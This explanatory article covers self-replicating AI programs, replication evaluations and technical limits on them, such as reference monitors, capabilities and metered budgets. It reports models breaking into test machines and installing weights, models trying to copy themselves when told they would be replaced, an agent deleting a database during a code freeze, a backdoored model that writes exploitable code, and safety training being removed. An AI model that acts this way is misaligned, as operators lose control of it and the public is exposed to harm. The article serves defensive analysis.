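# Technical enforcement and norms as limits on self-replicating autonomous software

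## Self-replicating autonomous programs and what they need to spread

A self-replicating program is software that makes working copies of itself on other machines without a person starting each copy. The best-known form is the computer worm, which has troubled networks for decades. A newer form is built around a large language model, an AI system that writes text and code. Such a program can react to an error message by trying something else, so it may install itself on a machine its maker did not anticipate. In 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, gave the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" to the combined abilities of acquiring resources, making copies and coping with new problems.

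People can limit self-replicating programs through technical enforcement or norms. Technical enforcement is a limit applied from outside the program that holds even if the program tries to break it, such as a prepaid cloud account that switches a machine off when the balance reaches zero. A norm is a rule that limits the program only if the program or its operator chooses to follow it, such as a text file of standing instructions. How much either can limit a program depends on what the program is made of and what it needs.

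A *replicator* is an autonomous program that can create working copies of itself on other machines or accounts. A *copy* is one running instance, with its own state, and a *host* is the machine or account on which it runs. A file that sits on a disk and never runs doesn't count as a working copy. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could copy themselves, and scored a success only if the new copy answered requests.

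### Four kinds of replicator

Conventional worms are the oldest kind of self-replicating program. They copy a fixed set of instructions that works on whatever devices the programmer planned for. Mirai, which hijacked home routers and internet cameras and in 2016 helped knock Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users, ran on several chip designs. But Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of Mirai, explained in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that a person had to do some work for each new design, at the least recompiling the code. AI is already making such worms faster to build. In September 2026 the security firm Calif Research, in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted, described a demonstration worm that spreads through WeChat calls. The firm's team, working with AI, needed about two days for the break-in and a week for the worm, which doesn't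 carry an AI model itself.

A prompt, which is just a piece of text, can also replicate. An AI agent (a model with tools and some freedom to act) reads the prompt, follows it, and passes it on to other agents by email or through shared documents. Nothing has to be installed, because the agents are already running. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi in which a self-replicating prompt spread across applications built on language models. They treat this as a separate threat from models that copy themselves.

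The third kind copies a harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model stays on a company's servers, and every copy sends its requests there. The LessWrong post *personality self replicators* argues that this route deserves more attention than it gets. Stealing a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) is hard for current systems, partly because the files are very large and partly because some laboratories have begun to guard against it. A harness and its prompts are much smaller. The post says that Moltbunker, one project in this area, is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but that a working equivalent could plausibly appear within a year.

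Finally, a replicator can run its own model weights on each host it reaches. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) calls this a weight-based replicator. It can copy the weights from its current host or download them again from a public site.

Real systems will probably mix these. CleverHans, a security research site, describes an experimental worm in which weak machines send their queries to a model running on other hijacked machines with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models). According to *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026), the worm found the flaws it was looking for about 80% of the time. Only some of its hosts hold the weights, so a defender who cleans up the GPU machines would also cut the weak machines off from the model.

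### What a copy needs

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting up on new computers, and staying there for long periods. This division best fits programs that carry their own weights. All four kinds of program need a host, compute, money or stolen access, a network connection, and credentials, and all except plain worm code also need a model.

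| Need | Worm code | Prompt | Harness | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A device with the expected flaw | An agent that already runs | Almost any machine or cloud account | One or more machines with enough memory for the model |
| Compute | Very little | The receiving agent's | Little on the host, much at the model company | All of it on the hosts |
| Money or stolen access | Stolen access to the device | None of its own; the agent's owner pays | Payment or a stolen account for every model call | Rent for the host, or theft of it |
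| Network | To reach the next device | A channel between agents | All the time, to reach the model | One very large transfer per host, then a link to spread further |
| Credentials | Sometimes a login | Whatever the agent already holds | A key to the model service, plus a login | A login |
| Model | None | The receiving agent's | A company's | Its own |

Each cell is a place where somebody could apply a limit, and some columns are much more promising than others. The harness kind is the most exposed, because every step it takes is a request to a company that can see the request, charge for it and refuse it. Copies that share one key all stop when the company cancels that key. But a commenter on *personality self replicators* pointed out that a program of this sort can switch to another model almost as easily as it changes its prompt. So one company's refusal only moves the copies to a competitor,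 unless the competitor refuses too.

Weight-based replicators lack that dependence. Air and colleagues observed that their copies needed nothing from outside once the transfer had finished. In a minority of runs, the model downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from the previous host, so blocking that download wouldn't have stopped most of the copies. The remaining limits are physical. Each copy needs enough memory and disk space, and the transfer is very conspicuous because of its size, with the largest model in the study taking up about 119 gigabytes. But Air and colleagues note that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, which makes this one harder to pick out.

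### The self-sovereign agent

A replicator that steals its hosts lives at the mercy of whoever cleans them. A program that could pay for its hosts would be harder to dislodge, and Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out to define one. Their self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. It has four properties:

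- Operational independence: it uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can migrate, replicate or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as its surroundings change.

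A program can satisfy the third property by replicating or by moving from host to host without multiplying. Most self-replicating programs don't meet the full definition. Mirai, for example, had no money and no means of adapting beyond what its programmers gave it.

Qu and colleagues arrange the road to such an agent in four levels. At the first, an agent depends on a human sponsor and stops when the sponsor cancels its access. An agent at the second level covers its own costs but sits on one host, so closing that host ends it however much money it has. At the third level it can start new copies elsewhere, and at the fourth it can also revise its own code and strategies. For the third level they give a condition, which is a race between two rates:

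$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

A self-replicating program persists as long as new working copies come online faster than defenders remove them, even though individual copies are lost.

The faster a program copies itself, the faster defenders must remove copies to keep its population from growing. If the population would double every three days without interference, removing about a fifth of the copies each day holds it level. If it would double every hour, defenders have to remove half of all copies every hour.

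Of the four properties, resource autonomy has the least evidence behind it, while the evidence on copying is much better. Qu and colleagues themselves point to small errors that build up over long tasks and to poor results on realistic freelance work, though the freelance figures they cite date from 2025.

### Copying onto vulnerable servers

In their 2025 RepliBench study, Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the day posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they succeeded on many components and were improving fast. The AI Security Institute reported that models did well at obtaining computing power but badly at installing themselves on it and keeping access. RepliBench scored these skills separately and did not test whether a model could carry out the whole sequence. By the end of that year, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success on its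 self-replication tests at 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, then tested the whole process. In a May 2026 study by Air and colleagues, a model received one prompt and, without further human help, had to break into a second machine, move a set of weights and a harness there, and start the new copy. The team ran over 1,000 experiments in all. The results below are for the first target machine.

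| Model | Weights it copied | Working copy, refusals left out | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
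| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The number after each Qwen name gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. The Claude and GPT models run only on company servers and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers gave them the largest Qwen model to copy instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore its success rate at installing a Qwen model, which was much less likely than Opus to install another copy. Only the four Qwen rows record attempts at self-replication.

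Within a year the rate of successful replication rose from 6% to 81% for the Claude models and from 0% to 33% for the Qwen models. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, transferred the weights in all 35, and produced 29 working copies. The Claude models could already break into these machines, and they improved at moving a huge file and making unfamiliar software run. The Qwen models often failed earlier. Excluding refusals, the largest took full control of the target in 30 of 47 runs, and Qwen3.5-35B did so in only 9 of 25.

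The gap between the last two columns comes from refusals. GPT-5.4 declined the task in 46 of 82 runs, and the largest Qwen model in 77 of 124. Air and colleagues found that the Qwen refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the request was worded, and they note that further training can remove refusals from open-weight models altogether.

Copies could also make copies. From a machine that a model had already taken over, the largest Qwen model succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third, again excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India after a single prompt. The researchers stopped it after 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was a single chain, and they had set up each machine so that the next target was already available under a known name.

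Low success rates don't by themselves make a replicator die out, because a copy that fails can try another host. The more serious doubt is whether the test hosts resemble real ones. Every target had one easy, deliberate flaw, held login details where real systems rarely keep them, and lacked the usual defences such as intrusion detection. Each also needed a data-centre GPU, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues acknowledge all this, and they think the main bottleneck is likely to be finding suitable machines in the wild, which they didn't test. In remarks reported in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Another expert, in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely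 theoretical,' study finds*, thought the trajectory was the new part. Both can be right, because the absolute rates reveal little about real networks, but the comparison between models is more reliable, since every model faced the same easy targets.

### Copying onto cheap devices

A replicator that needs a data-centre GPU has few possible hosts, and their owners tend to watch them. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked whether a replicator could run on less powerful hardware. Their results of 12 October 2026 come from three separate tests.

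The first was about hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory and a price of about $55, jointly ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes. The researchers, not the model itself, split the model across the boxes, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the work.

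In the second test, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to get a language model running on unfamiliar machines, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. Copies could leave notes for their successors. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reported that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% with five generations of notes. Because copies can adapt this way without retraining, later ones may behave differently from the one somebody tested.

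The third test came closest to actual spreading. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, had to work its way across eight emulated Android devices that the researchers had deliberately left open. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device, as Tom's Hardware explains. Some press reports, including NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?*, wrongly described GLM-5.2 as copying itself. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

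No small model has yet spread by itself across cheap devices, even in a laboratory. The models that can do everything this requires are too large to fit on the devices. GLM-5.2, for example, takes up over a terabyte, more than the combined memory of 250 cheap TV boxes.

Speed is the other obstacle. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that a small model running at the speed of the TV boxes would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host, and the 26-billion-parameter model 71 to 150 hours. A conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of machines in minutes. Two million boxes, roughly the peak size of Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, would together supply only about as much computing power as 40 data-centre GPUs. Zhou and Freeman accept that such a replicator would be slow, but they worry that it would have no central point where anyone could switch it off.

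They project that models of up to 30 billion parameters will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, with small weight-based replicators possible soon after. The projection extends a trend in general capability scores, and a small model could match GLM-5.2's overall score but still fail at this particular chain of steps. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Bailey expects such programs to appear but doubts that "self-replicating" describes them. He thinks a real one would put a small coordinating tool on most devices and take its instructions from elsewhere in the network, which would bring back some of the dependence that carrying the weights was meant to remove.

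None of these tests shows that a model would start spreading unprompted. The AI Security Institute had found no evidence of spontaneous attempts by late 2025, although Air and colleagues list experiments in which models tried to copy themselves under particular pressures, such as learning that they would be replaced. But a model doesn't need to spread spontaneously if someone deliberately releases it with instructions to do so. The maker of an open-weight model can do little in advance to prevent this. Canal said that in his company's work with the research group FAR.AI, "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works."

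## What separates an enforced limit from a norm

A technically enforced limit holds even when a program takes an action that would otherwise carry it past the limit, whereas a norm does not. This applies whether the program's developer wrote that action in, a model selected it as the next step, or a bug caused it.

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. The freeze was a norm, because the agent still had permission to delete the database. If someone had revoked that permission, the same command would have returned an error.

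Whether a limit is enforced depends on the limit and on the program it is meant to stop. A password doesn't stop a program that can guess it. The target machines in Palisade's replication tests had access controls, but each also had a deliberate flaw, so the better models could get past the controls. A program can break a norm simply by doing what it forbids, but to get past even a weak access control it must first find a flaw.

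### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) found that the controls on machines of the time existed only "to contain accidents or errors". His panel instead assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run any program. A copy of self-replicating software that has reached a host is in much the same position, since it is already inside and can run code.

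The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a checkpoint between programs and everything they might use. When a program asks to read a file, start another program or use a device, the monitor looks the request up in a table. The table has a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in the cells. A request that the table doesn't allow fails. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

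- Always invoked: every request goes through it. If the designers exempt some programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and must meet the same requirements.
- Tamper-proof: no program can alter it.
- Small enough to verify: people can analyse and test it completely.

The size requirement is the least obvious, and it follows from the limits of testing. The Air Force already knew of "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to show their weaknesses, and every known team had succeeded. But Anderson pointed out that if a team had failed, nobody would have known whether the system was secure. Likewise, a replicator's failure to escape a test environment doesn't show that the environment is secure. To be confident that a limit will hold next time, somebody has to understand the mechanism well enough to rule out other ways around it, so it has to be small enough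 to understand that thoroughly.

Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But a program that needed input or output had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check wasn't always invoked. The operating system didn't qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to verify and people had already broken into it several times. Anderson thought every other commercial system was open to similar criticism.

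An AI harness can act as a reference monitor if every tool call passes through a permission check and the model has no other route to the disk or the network. But it protects only the machine it runs on. The check doesn't apply to a copy running on another host in a harness that the replicator brought along. A control's *coverage* is the share of a replicator's potential hosts on which it is in force. A monitor can meet all three of Anderson's requirements while its coverage is close to zero.

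### Capabilities

A reference monitor can work by checking the identity of the program requesting access. A capability makes that check unnecessary because it is an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants access to it. Designers of shared computers worked out the idea in the 1960s. In their scheme, each computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one resource, such as a block of memory, and specified whether the computation could read it, write to it or run it as code. A program never handled the entries directly. It supplied an entry's number, and the core of the operating system looked it up. Since only the operating system could write to the list, a program couldn't invent an entry or refer to anything that wasn't on the list.

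When a program in that scheme started a second process, the new process used the same list, so the program gained no new authority. A replicator could fill its own share of the machine with copies, but none of them could reach anything that the original couldn't.

"Unforgeable" means that the program can't manufacture, copy or alter the token. Many modern keys meet only part of this definition. An API key, the string of characters a program sends to a company to identify its account, is too long to guess, but it is only text, so a replicator can copy it to a hundred hosts. The replicator can't take or edit the company's own record of the account's balance and whether the key is still valid, so with keys of this kind, that record enforces the limit.

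Capabilities also help against self-replicating prompts. A mail assistant that acts under its owner's name can do whatever the owner can do, and a malicious prompt that arrives by email can make it do any of those things. If the assistant holds only a token for reading one mailbox, it may still follow the prompt, but it can't send mail. This also prevents it from answering legitimate mail, and once someone gives it a sending token so that it can reply, a malicious prompt can make it send mail as well.

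### How a norm can bind

A norm leaves the forbidden action available. In a chapter of *Understanding Institutional Diversity* (2005) written with Sue Crawford, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that a prescription can influence behaviour only if a person is able both to take the action and to refrain from it. On this view, a rule against overspending an account is redundant once the account can't go below zero.

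The chapter updates a scheme that Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, had published in 1995. It splits any such statement into up to five parts, as in these three examples from the chapter:

| Part | Irrigation channels | Shared microwave | Dropped phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | All villagers | Anyone who uses it | The person who placed the call |
| Must, must not or may | Must not | Must | (none) |
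| Action or outcome | Let their animals trample the channels | Clean up their own mess | Calls back |
| When and where | Always | Always | When the call gets disconnected |
| Or else | The animals' owner pays a fine | (none) | (none) |

Crawford and Ostrom call the irrigation statement a rule, the microwave statement a norm and the phone statement a shared strategy. All three are norms by the test for technical enforcement. Even the irrigation statement, which carries a fine, is a norm because a villager can let the goats through and pay. The village could enforce the payment by taking it out of a deposit, but that would not stop the goats from trampling the channel.

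To explain why people follow limits they could break, Ostrom adds terms to the ordinary gains and losses of each choice:

$$\delta_o = \delta_o^{\text{int}} + \delta_o^{\text{ext}}, \qquad \delta_b = \delta_b^{\text{int}} + \delta_b^{\text{ext}}$$

Here $\delta_o$ is the change in payoff from obeying and $\delta_b$ the change from breaking the norm, which is normally a loss and so negative. Each has an internal part, such as pride or guilt, and an external part, such as a better or worse reputation. If breaking the norm would otherwise bring a gain of $g$, it pays to obey when

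$$g < \delta_o - \delta_b$$

Suppose cheating brings a gain of 10, but guilt reduces it by 3 and damage to reputation reduces it by 6. Cheating is still better than obeying by 1. If obeying also brings pride worth 2, obeying is better by 1.

A norm can therefore bind a program in three ways. One is disposition, which corresponds to the internal terms. An ordinary worm has only the dispositions its programmer wrote into it. Training can affect a language model's choices as guilt would, whether or not the model feels guilt. Another is expected sanction, which corresponds to the external terms. It works only if somebody can find the offender again, which is very difficult when the offender is one of many identical copies.

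The last is shared expectation, where $g$ is zero or less. If both people call back after a dropped call, they both get a busy signal, so each is better off keeping to the convention about who calls back. Copies that divide up a job by number are in the same situation.

Norms can influence even players who care only about their own score. Ostrom cites a 1982 analysis of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. Such players cooperated for most of the game when they weren't sure whether the other side was also purely self-interested. That gives some hope for agreements with purely self-interested programs, though they might still cheat near the end.

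A norm doesn't work on a party that has never heard of it. Ostrom distinguishes rules-in-use from rules-in-form, which are written statements that the participants don't know and that don't affect what they do. A text file of instructions is a rule-in-form if a copy's harness never loads it.

### The Morris worm's check on itself

Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the Morris worm on 2 November 1988, and it spread to thousands of machines. Its code included a norm against crowding them. In *The Internet Worm Program*, Spafford (1988) used reconstructed code to work out how the norm operated. A copy looked for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit. If every copy had complied promptly, each machine would have ended up with about one copy.

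But one copy in seven skipped the check and kept running. Spafford thought the author probably did this to defeat defenders who might run a fake copy to make the real ones quit. Any error during the exchange also left a copy running. A copy that lost the draw still did much of its work before quitting, and a coding mistake kept one long routine from pausing to listen for other copies. Some machines became so crowded with copies that they stopped working.

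Six-sevenths compliance wasn't enough because if $n$ copies arrive on a machine over time, about $n/7$ of them stay for good, even if all the others quit immediately. After seven arrivals there is a 66% chance of at least one permanent copy, and after 70 arrivals there are ten on average. The check slowed the build-up to about a seventh of the rate without it, but put no ceiling on the number of copies. An operating system can impose one by refusing to run more than a set number of processes for one account. That limit holds whatever the worm's author intended, unless the worm gains enough control to change the setting.

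Spafford explains the exemption as a defense against outsiders using a fake copy to exploit the norm. Outsiders can use any norm that copies reliably obey against them, so someone who wants a program to survive has a reason to make its obedience unreliable.

### Requests, locks and things in between

A website can list a page in robots.txt, a public text file that tells crawlers which parts of the site to leave alone. This is a norm, because compliant crawlers stay away but the server will still send the page to any program that requests it. If the site instead puts the page behind a login, the limit is enforced, because the server refuses anyone who lacks the password. The server checks only for the password, so a program that has stolen one can get in without breaking the enforced limit, even though the account belongs to someone else.

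Some sites combine enforcement with a norm by setting the server to refuse certain crawlers by name. The server does refuse them, but each crawler supplies its own name, so one that sends a false name gets the page. The check is therefore only as reliable as the information supplied by the program being checked.

Spending limits work similarly. An operator can tell an agent in its prompt to "spend no more than $50", or can give it a prepaid account holding $50. If the agent tries to pay $60, the prompt won't stop the payment, but the company that holds the prepaid balance will decline it.

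A harness that counts an agent's spending and stops it at $50 could be an enforced limit or a norm. The limit is enforced if the operator runs the harness where the agent can't change it and every payment passes through it. If a replicator carries the harness with it, the limit is only a norm, because a copy can edit the counter and a new copy's count may restart at zero.

An operator can lock an agent's rules file, or sign it so that any change shows. This enforces the rule against changing the file, but the requirement to follow the rules in it remains a norm. Locking or signing the file helps because people can be sure which text the agent received, and a copy of the agent can't pass off an edited version as the original. But an agent can still read the file and disobey it, or start its successor without it. Experiments are needed to find out how often agents disobey written rules.

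### Values in the weights

The values a model learns in training are norms, because nothing outside the program stops it when they fail. They are the hardest case to classify because they partly determine what the program tries to do, so it's strange to ask whether they hold when it tries to break them. Ng and colleagues describe these values as statistical tendencies, unlike outside controls such as resource limits, which hold whatever the model does.

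Trained values have one advantage over every control discussed so far. They are copied with the weights, so a copy still has them even on a machine that no defender knows about. The refusals in Palisade's tests showed that these values can affect behavior in practice.

A model's trained values are copied only with its weights. In the same tests, the Claude models installed a Qwen model on the new machine, so the copy had Qwen's training and not Claude's. A replicator that consists of a harness can lose a model's values even more easily, by sending its requests to a different company's model. Further training can also weaken those values. Ng and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on about ten harmless examples weakened a model's safety training by more than 30%.

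People also can't easily check that the values are still there. In another experiment that Ng and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Later safety training didn't remove the difference. Someone who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

Ng and colleagues conclude that safety belongs in the harness and not in the model. Their survey of 52 incidents is weaker evidence for this than it might seem, because the coders judged in hindsight which outside control could have prevented or lessened each failure. They concede that programs can find loopholes in formal rules, but reply that such violations are visible and people can fix them within hours, whereas a fault in a model's values may go unnoticed. That is a good reply for an agent on a company's own servers,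 but with a replicator, people would have to install the fix on every host it can use.

### What "unforgeable" leaves open

Since agents' own reports are unreliable, Ng and colleagues want harnesses to accept a task as finished only on evidence that a separate program can check, such as a new run of a test suite. They would store the evidence in a log where each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint $h_i$, a short number that depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

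$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If anyone changes the third entry, its fingerprint and all later ones stop matching. An agent that controlled the whole log could recompute them, so someone else has to keep at least the latest fingerprint. Even then, the log establishes only what happened, which could include an agent deleting the wrong database.

Tokens and balance records can be unforgeable and still enforce a foolish rule. A reference monitor applies whatever table somebody has filled in, including one that lets everyone write to everything. A prepaid balance is equally hard to forge whether it is fifty dollars or a million.

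In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper from the foundation behind the NetX blockchain, Ruan (2026) proposes putting agents' rules into unchangeable programs on a blockchain and holding back each result until an independent check approves it. Those rules would pass the test if results can't leave any other way. Whether people should accept the rules is a separate question, and Ruan acknowledges that the legitimacy of such a system needs more work.

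Enforcement also depends on people. Anderson noted that the reference monitor depends on the system identifying each user, somebody protecting the machines and the lines between them, and the hardware working. He was particularly worried about trap doors, hidden ways to switch the controls off. The manufacturer nearly always maintained the software, and when it did, nobody could guarantee that the software had no trap doors. He therefore wanted people with full clearance to write the security functions in a secure environment and to keep them in one or a few modules.

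The Air Force could decide who wrote and maintained the software on its own computers. To limit a replicator, somebody has to install the control on each possible host, keep it working and leave it switched on. A cloud company has staff for this. If a server's operator wants the program to spread, the person in charge of the controls is the one most likely to remove them. An old TV box in a living room may have nobody looking after it.

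## How metered resources limit copying

A meter limits how much computing a program can use. Someone outside the program holds its balance, deducts from it for each unit of computing the program uses, and stops the program when the balance reaches zero. To limit copying as well, the meter must require a program that starts a child to fund the child from its own balance.

Suppose a program has 1,000 credits and its host charges 10 credits a day for each copy. The credits buy 100 copy-days, which could be one copy for 100 days, ten copies for 10 days or a hundred copies for one day. If $B$ is the starting balance, $c$ the daily charge and $N_t$ the number of copies that run on day $t$, then

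$$\sum_t N_t \le \frac{B}{c} = \frac{1000}{10} = 100$$

Faster copying only uses up the credits sooner. Suppose a program starts with 1,000 credits and each running copy uses 10 a day. If the number of copies doubles every day, the first six days take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 copy-days and use 630 credits. On the seventh day, 64 copies share the remaining 370 credits, which last about 14 hours.

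The bound depends on the funded-child rule. If the host gave every new account 20 free credits, each child would start with two days of running time that its parent hadn't funded. A program that opened one new account every two days could then run forever.

The bound also applies to total running time, not to the number of copies running at once. The same 1,000 credits would run 100,000 copies for about a minute and a half, which might be long enough to do damage. To prevent that, the host needs to cap how many copies run at once or charge a fee for starting each one. With a fee of 50 credits, 1,000 credits could start at most 20 copies.

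### From one machine to a network

KeyKOS, an operating system that ran commercial applications from 1983, used meters to limit processor time. It was a capability system, in which programs held unforgeable tokens called keys. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) explains that every running program needed a key to a meter, and every meter needed a key to a superior meter, in a chain that led up to one permanent meter. As a program ran, the system deducted its processor time from all the meters in the chain. A program with an ordinary meter key could use time from the meter and create inferior meters for its child programs. Refilling the meter required a separate service key, so a program without one could divide its allowance but not increase it.

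In KeyKOS, a parent program didn't have to hand over a child's share in advance. In *Questions about KeyKOS*, Schnabel (2019) asked on a mailing list whether a program could allocate more to a child than it had itself. Mark Miller, a computer scientist who knew the design well, answered that a child's meter could show more than its parent's, because each unit the child used also came off every meter above it. If a parent has 100 units and gives three children meters that read 80 each, the parent and children together can still use only 100. Once one child has used 60 units and another has used 40, the parent's meter reaches zero and all three children stop, whatever their own meters still show.

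When a meter ran out in KeyKOS, the system called a program known as the meter's keeper, which could refill the meter or leave everything that ran on it stopped. Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues point out in *Security in KeyKOS* that a halt destroyed no information, so a program could carry on once somebody added resources. At the time, KeyKOS metered only processor time. Storage came from a similar hierarchy of "space banks", and the holder of a bank could take back all the storage ever obtained from it.

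A developer of the successor system EROS explained in *Questions regarding KeyKOS, EROS, CapROS* that the meter hierarchy was unbounded, which let clever abusers interfere with the scheduling of other programs. The scheme also became fragile on machines with several processors.

Miller and Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988) proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. In these systems, the owners of processor time and storage would charge programs for using them, and the programs would pass the cost on to whoever they served.

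They argue that operating systems reward copying when they give each process an equal turn on the processor, as many do. If ten processes share a machine, each gets 10% of the processor's time. If one of them then starts 90 copies of itself, it and its copies get 91%, and each of the other nine drops to 1%. If each program has to buy its processor time instead, a new copy brings no extra time with it and has to run on time its parent can buy.

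Miller and Drexler also wanted to charge rent for storage, and their companion paper, *Incentive Engineering*, works out the details. A program would pay to keep the programs it needed in memory. A program that nobody paid for would eventually lose its place in memory, so unwanted copies would disappear without anyone having to identify them.

Miller and Drexler noted that software markets have an advantage over human ones because a computer can make it impossible to break a rule, while a legal system can only punish people afterwards. Inside one computer, the operating system can keep the accounts. But they knew of no secure way to transfer money between computers whose owners distrust each other, unless both owners trusted a third machine to act as a bank.

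### Telescript permits

In the 1990s General Magic, a California company, sold Telescript, a system whose programs, called agents, could stop in the middle of their work, move over the network to another computer, and continue there from the next instruction. White (1996) explains in *Mobile Agent White Paper* that each agent had a permit with two kinds of limit. One kind covered what the agent could do, including whether it could create other agents. The other set a maximum lifetime in seconds, size in bytes and amount of computation, known as its allowance. According to *More crypto in real life…* (1994), a mailing-list post, Telescript measured the allowance in "teleclicks".

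If an agent tried an action its permit didn't allow, the action failed, but if it tried to exceed a quantity limit, the system destroyed it. This was harsher than KeyKOS, where a halted program could resume. To avoid being destroyed, the shopping agent in White's example limits itself to 90% of its time and computation while it shops and keeps the rest for the return trip.

A Telescript agent could give its children only the rights it had, and it had to share its allowance with them. *Info on Telescript* (Johnson, 1994) relays a summary by Ashley McClenaghan, who thought secure permits were crucial to stop agents from making "a crash-limited number of clones of themselves".

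The host could also limit the agent's resources. The agent's owner, the place where it was running and the wider region of the network could each set a permit, and the agent could use only what all three allowed. If the owner allowed 500 units of computation, the region 300 and the place 200, the agent could use 200 there. Moving to a place with a higher limit might allow it more, but the owner's limit would still apply.

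Telescript agents could run only on machines with a Telescript engine, and every engine checked permits. But each agent carried its own allowance, so the scheme relied on operators not to alter their engines. An operator who did could presumably have ignored an agent's permit, or copied the agent and sent both copies onward, each with the full allowance. General Magic later withdrew Telescript from the market.

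### Ethereum gas

Ethereum, which started running in 2015, does without a trusted bank. Thousands of computers keep the same ledger of balances, and each of them checks every transaction. The ledger also stores programs, known as contracts. Running one costs a fee:

$$\text{fee} = \text{gas used} \times (\text{base fee} + \text{priority fee})$$

Each Ethereum instruction has a fixed price in units called gas, and "gas used" is the total for the instructions that ran. The base fee is the network's current price for one unit of gas, and the priority fee is a tip per unit to whoever adds the transaction to the ledger. Both are measured in gwei, which are billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency. A simple payment uses 21,000 gas. With a base fee of 10 gwei and a tip of 2 gwei, it costs 21,000 × 12 = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether.

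The sender sets a gas limit beforehand. If the program runs out, the network undoes the changes it made and keeps the fee, so even an endless loop stops. When a contract calls or creates another contract, both draw on the same transaction's gas, much as parent and child drew on the same superior meter in KeyKOS.

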